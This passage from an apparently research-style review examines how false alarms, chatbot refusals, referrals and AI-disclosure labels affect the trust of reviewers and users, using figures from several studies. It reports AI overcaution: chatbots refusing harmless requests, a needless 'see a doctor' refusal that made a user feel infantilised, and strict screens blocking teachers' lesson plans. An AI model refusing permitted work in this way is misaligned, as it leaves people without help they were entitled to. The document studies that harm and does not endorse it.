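| Sensitivity to failures (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

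Students whose alarm often went off falsely took four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students whose alarm was never wrong. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alarm.

Compliance is how a person responds to an alarm, and reliance is how they respond to its silence. False alarms damaged both. The alarm that gave them never missed a failure, and the students knew which kind of error to expect, so they could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But they controlled the target worse than the perfect-alarm group even in trials where the alarm stayed silent, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Misses reduced only reliance in this experiment, though other research has found they can slightly weaken compliance too.

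The students still agreed with 93% of correct alarms, but they also wrongly agreed with 35% of false ones. If reviewers behaved the same way, they would catch most of the faults that a screen flagged but would also reject or rewrite about a third of the good drafts it flagged. Slower responses could be welcome at a review checkpoint if the reviewer spent the extra time reading.

In the experiment, 44% of the alarms were false, but flags at a real checkpoint may be wrong much more often. In the hypothetical service with 1,000 drafts a day, 75% of the loose screen's holds and 91% of the strict screen's are on good drafts. At those rates, reviewers might well start approving flagged drafts without checking them properly, but the experiment cannot confirm this. It was also small, with about eight students in each group. The false-alarm group heard 72 alarms and the miss group heard 8, so some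 of the harm may have come from the interruptions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they controlled the target, so the evidence that false alarms are worse than misses comes mainly from the gauge.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people may react more to false alarms than to misses because false alarms are easier to notice. The difference is probably larger at a selective checkpoint, where a reviewer sees every good draft the screen sends her but usually doesn't see the faulty ones it releases. She may conclude that the screen is too strict even when it also releases many faulty drafts.

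However, a fall in the catch rate does not necessarily mean that reviewers have lost trust. Edakoth, Howard and Shuggi (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, tested 801 people on false matches from four commercial face recognition systems at three security settings. Reviewers caught some false matches but did worse at stricter settings. A stricter setting accepts only closer matches, so the remaining false ones probably show people who look very alike. A screen that removes obvious errors could similarly leave reviewers with the hardest ones, and their catch rate would fall even if they checked as carefully as before.

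### What people say about a refusal

The most detailed experiment on end users examined the wording of refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had 480 people in the United States each put eight requests to chatbots, such as how to make a fire without matches. Participants imagined a harmless or harmful reason for each request, then rated a reply the researchers had prepared. The table gives average ratings out of 7, calculated from the study's regression results.

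| Reply | Satisfaction | Likelihood of using the chatbot again | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.49 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Vague partial answer | 4.11 | 4.28 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 3.24 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Explaining a refusal helped, as it did in earlier user studies that *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises. A partial answer helped much more, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it as the best way to refuse.

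That recommendation is risky for an advice service, because the partial answers in the experiment were deliberately vague and did not mention that anything was missing. Participants still rated them as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason. A person asking about an overpaid benefit could assume such an answer was complete and miss the deadline for a challenge. A partial answer that states what it leaves out would be safer, but the experiment did not test one, and users might like it less.

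Participants also had no real need for the answers, and saying they would return did not commit them to doing so. Votes from real users show a similar pattern. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of refusals in chat logs, cites Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. Refusing on ethical grounds reduced a model's share of wins from 36% to 8%. But those voters saw the refusal beside another answer, which would make the refusal look especially unhelpful.

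### What people do after a refusal

Measuring behaviour is harder because people who ask risky questions tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. Kireyev gets around this by using the randomness of language models, which sometimes refuse one request and answer an almost identical one. He compared such conversations in two large public collections and adjusted statistically for the content and risk of the requests. He measured whether the user sent another message after the first reply.

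He had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a group of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment changed the results a great deal for some models. For Koala-13b, an early open model, the raw gap was 21 points, but the estimated effect of the refusal was only 3 points and could have been zero.

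The effect of a refusal depends on the users as well as the model. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered users' likelihood of continuing by 7.6 points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample with more risky requests. With GPT-3.5, refused users may have been more likely to continue, but 78% of their non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. A service that counted those messages as engagement would wrongly take them as a sign of satisfaction.

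These figures come from older models on sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, so they may not apply to patients or benefit claimants, but they can be used for a rough estimate for the hypothetical service. Its strict screen wrongly holds 288 more good drafts a day than the loose one. If the service refused those users outright, and each refusal raised the chance of leaving by 3 to 17 percentage points, about 9 to 49 more people would leave each day. The strict screen stops only 4.2 more faults a day, so about 2 to 12 people would leave for each extra fault stopped. That may be acceptable when the faults are dangerous medical advice, but not when they are errors in quiz questions. The number of people leaving could also be close to zero, since about half of Kireyev's comparisons showed no clear effect.

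A public service would need a different way to measure whether users leave. Someone who gets a complete answer from GOV.UK Chat has no reason to send another message, so a more informative measure would be whether people come back with their next question. If near-identical questions sometimes pass its checks and sometimes fail, the service could use Kireyev's method on its own logs. Labelling the refusals costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations.

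Comparing refused requests with similar answered ones works badly for the strictest systems. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests, often so predictably that it had answered too few similar ones for a comparison. A service that always blocks a topic would have the same problem, so it could not use its logs to measure the harm the block does.

A refusal also differs from a delay because a held draft may still arrive. There is no count from Eedi's trial of the pupils who cancelled while waiting for a tutor. The nearest figures Kireyev cites come from a 2020 study by Li and colleagues of moments when conversations with a banking chatbot stopped making progress. About 45% of the people who abandoned the chatbot for good did so after one such failure, and 90% after three or fewer. These figures don't show how likely one failure is to drive a user away, because they leave out users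 who had a failure and stayed.

### Referrals that feel like a dismissal

Many refusals end with advice to see a professional. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied how this feels to people who use chatbots for mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them.

One man told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt infantilised and began to wonder how the system might use what he had told it. A needless refusal can therefore make people less willing to confide in a service, as well as less satisfied with it.

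Another man was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help, but later thought it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. A woman who had received similar referrals was reluctant to call a crisis line because one had previously checked her location. The same referral can be useful to one person and almost worthless to another. Neither of them got a full handoff to a named person who already knew the case.

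In the survey, professionals rated example refusals as slightly more helpful than users did (4.07 compared with 3.64 on a seven-point scale), but with so few people, that gap could easily be chance. Both groups together rated the long-term effects better than the short-term ones (4.07 compared with 3.49), so a rating taken right after a refusal may exaggerate the lasting damage. Most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, which probably lowered all the scores.

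The interviews also suggest that vague answers may not stay popular. The woman who distrusted crisis lines said soft refusals can feel gentler to newcomers, but regular users learn to recognise the stock phrases. She preferred a flat refusal because she could tell what had happened. Zheng and colleagues showed each person only one vague answer, so their experiment could not detect whether opinions change with repeated use.

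### Telling people that a person checked

A service might win back some trust by telling users that a person reviews its answers. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this. In late 2023, 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system rated replies, written by doctors or GPT-3.5, to invented patient messages about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. Some replies had a label crediting a person or AI, sometimes falsely, and others had no label.

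Patients rated the AI's replies 0.30 points out of 5 higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. But labelling a reply as AI-written reduced satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with crediting a person. The label had about the same effect on AI-written and human-written replies, so with honest labels, an AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a human one. The researchers found no sign that the label mattered more for serious topics.

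Doctors had checked the AI's replies for accuracy, but no label in the experiment mentioned this, so the results measure the effect of disclosing AI, not of disclosing human review. In a follow-up survey, 33% of 893 patients chose "written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" as the best of five disclosures. That wording credits the doctor with the writing, which would be misleading if she had only glanced at the draft before approving it, as the doctors in Biro's experiment may sometimes have done.

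School research suggests people want to know what the reviewer did. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*. The student would accept feedback in an AI's words if it reflected the teacher's reading of the work, but not if the teacher had pasted it in unread. Some teachers expected that any mention of AI would make them look lazy. Several in government schools would not use AI to mark quizzes, even with an answer key, because pupils expected to see the teacher's effort.

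The researchers propose that a disclosure should report what the teacher checked and changed. For example, a teacher might write, "AI drafted this feedback. I checked the marks against the rubric and rewrote the comment on your conclusion." This gives a pupil much more information than an "AI-assisted" label, but evidence from the single student cannot show whether it would raise trust.

Pupils may also give a teacher's decision more weight than teachers expect. Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, showed 16 pupils and 15 teachers in Germany storyboards in which AI chose tasks or formed groups. Pupils wanted teachers to act as gatekeepers because teachers knew them better. Many teachers feared that pupils would trust the AI more, because pupils might suspect a teacher of hidden motives, such as separating troublemakers. How much a teacher's approval reassures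 a pupil depends on their relationship, though. One pupil disliked their current teacher and hardly spoke to them, so that teacher's approval of a quiz would probably do little to reassure the pupil.

Telling users that a human reviewed an answer can also raise their trust more than the review deserves. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations increased trust even when they barely supported the answer. The label "Checked by a doctor" could easily have the same effect, since patients cannot see how long the doctor spent checking.

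### Do strict holds build trust?

Users usually can't see the errors a strict service has spared them, which weakens the argument that strictness earns trust by making wrong answers rare. They notice a refusal immediately, but may not find out for months that they were given the wrong benefits deadline. A lenient service can therefore seem better than a strict one in the short run, even if it does more harm.

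Blocking may also protect one group and annoy another. Oak accepts needless blocks partly to protect young pupils, but teachers lose their lesson plans. A pupil who never hears about a block cannot trust Oak more because of it.

Strict holds have the most support when users understand the limit in advance. In the experiment on refusals, users' ratings of their willingness to return were much more closely related to their ratings of whether the reply matched expectations than to the reason for the request. The same people gave both ratings at the same time, so this doesn't prove that clearer expectations would help. But users and professionals in the mental health study also asked for the limits to be explained before a conversation gets personal. A patient who knows from the start that a physician must approve any diagnosis will probably see the wait as part of the service. A good fallback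 should also help, because the user still gets something useful.

The case that strict holds erode trust is strongest where most flags are false, or where a service refuses a harmless request and offers no useful next step. In the alarm experiment, students with the over-sensitive alarm apparently didn't trust its silence, though they had every reason to. This contradicts the hope that a strict screen will let reviewers relax about whatever it doesn't flag.

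None of these studies tested end users at several hold rates. Zheng and colleagues refused four of each participant's eight requests, and Kireyev measured the effect of a single refusal. Dixon and colleagues varied the number of false alarms, but only between none and 32 in 40, and they tested people in the reviewer's position. Any curve linking a service's hold rate to its users' trust is therefore an inference.

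The curve is probably not a straight line, because a person's experience depends on how often they use the service. Suppose someone makes ten requests that all produce good drafts, and each draft has the same independent chance of being needlessly held. The loose screen wrongly holds 10% of good drafts, so that person has a 7% chance of at least three needless holds. The chance rises to 83% under the strict screen, which wrongly holds 40%. If many people give up at the third failure, as the banking figures might suggest, then with four times as many needless holds, roughly twelve times as many people would reach that point.

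A service could test this on low-risk content, such as practice quizzes, by randomly assigning users to a stricter or looser screen for a month and counting how many return. It would need about 1,500 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the return rate from 60% to 55%.
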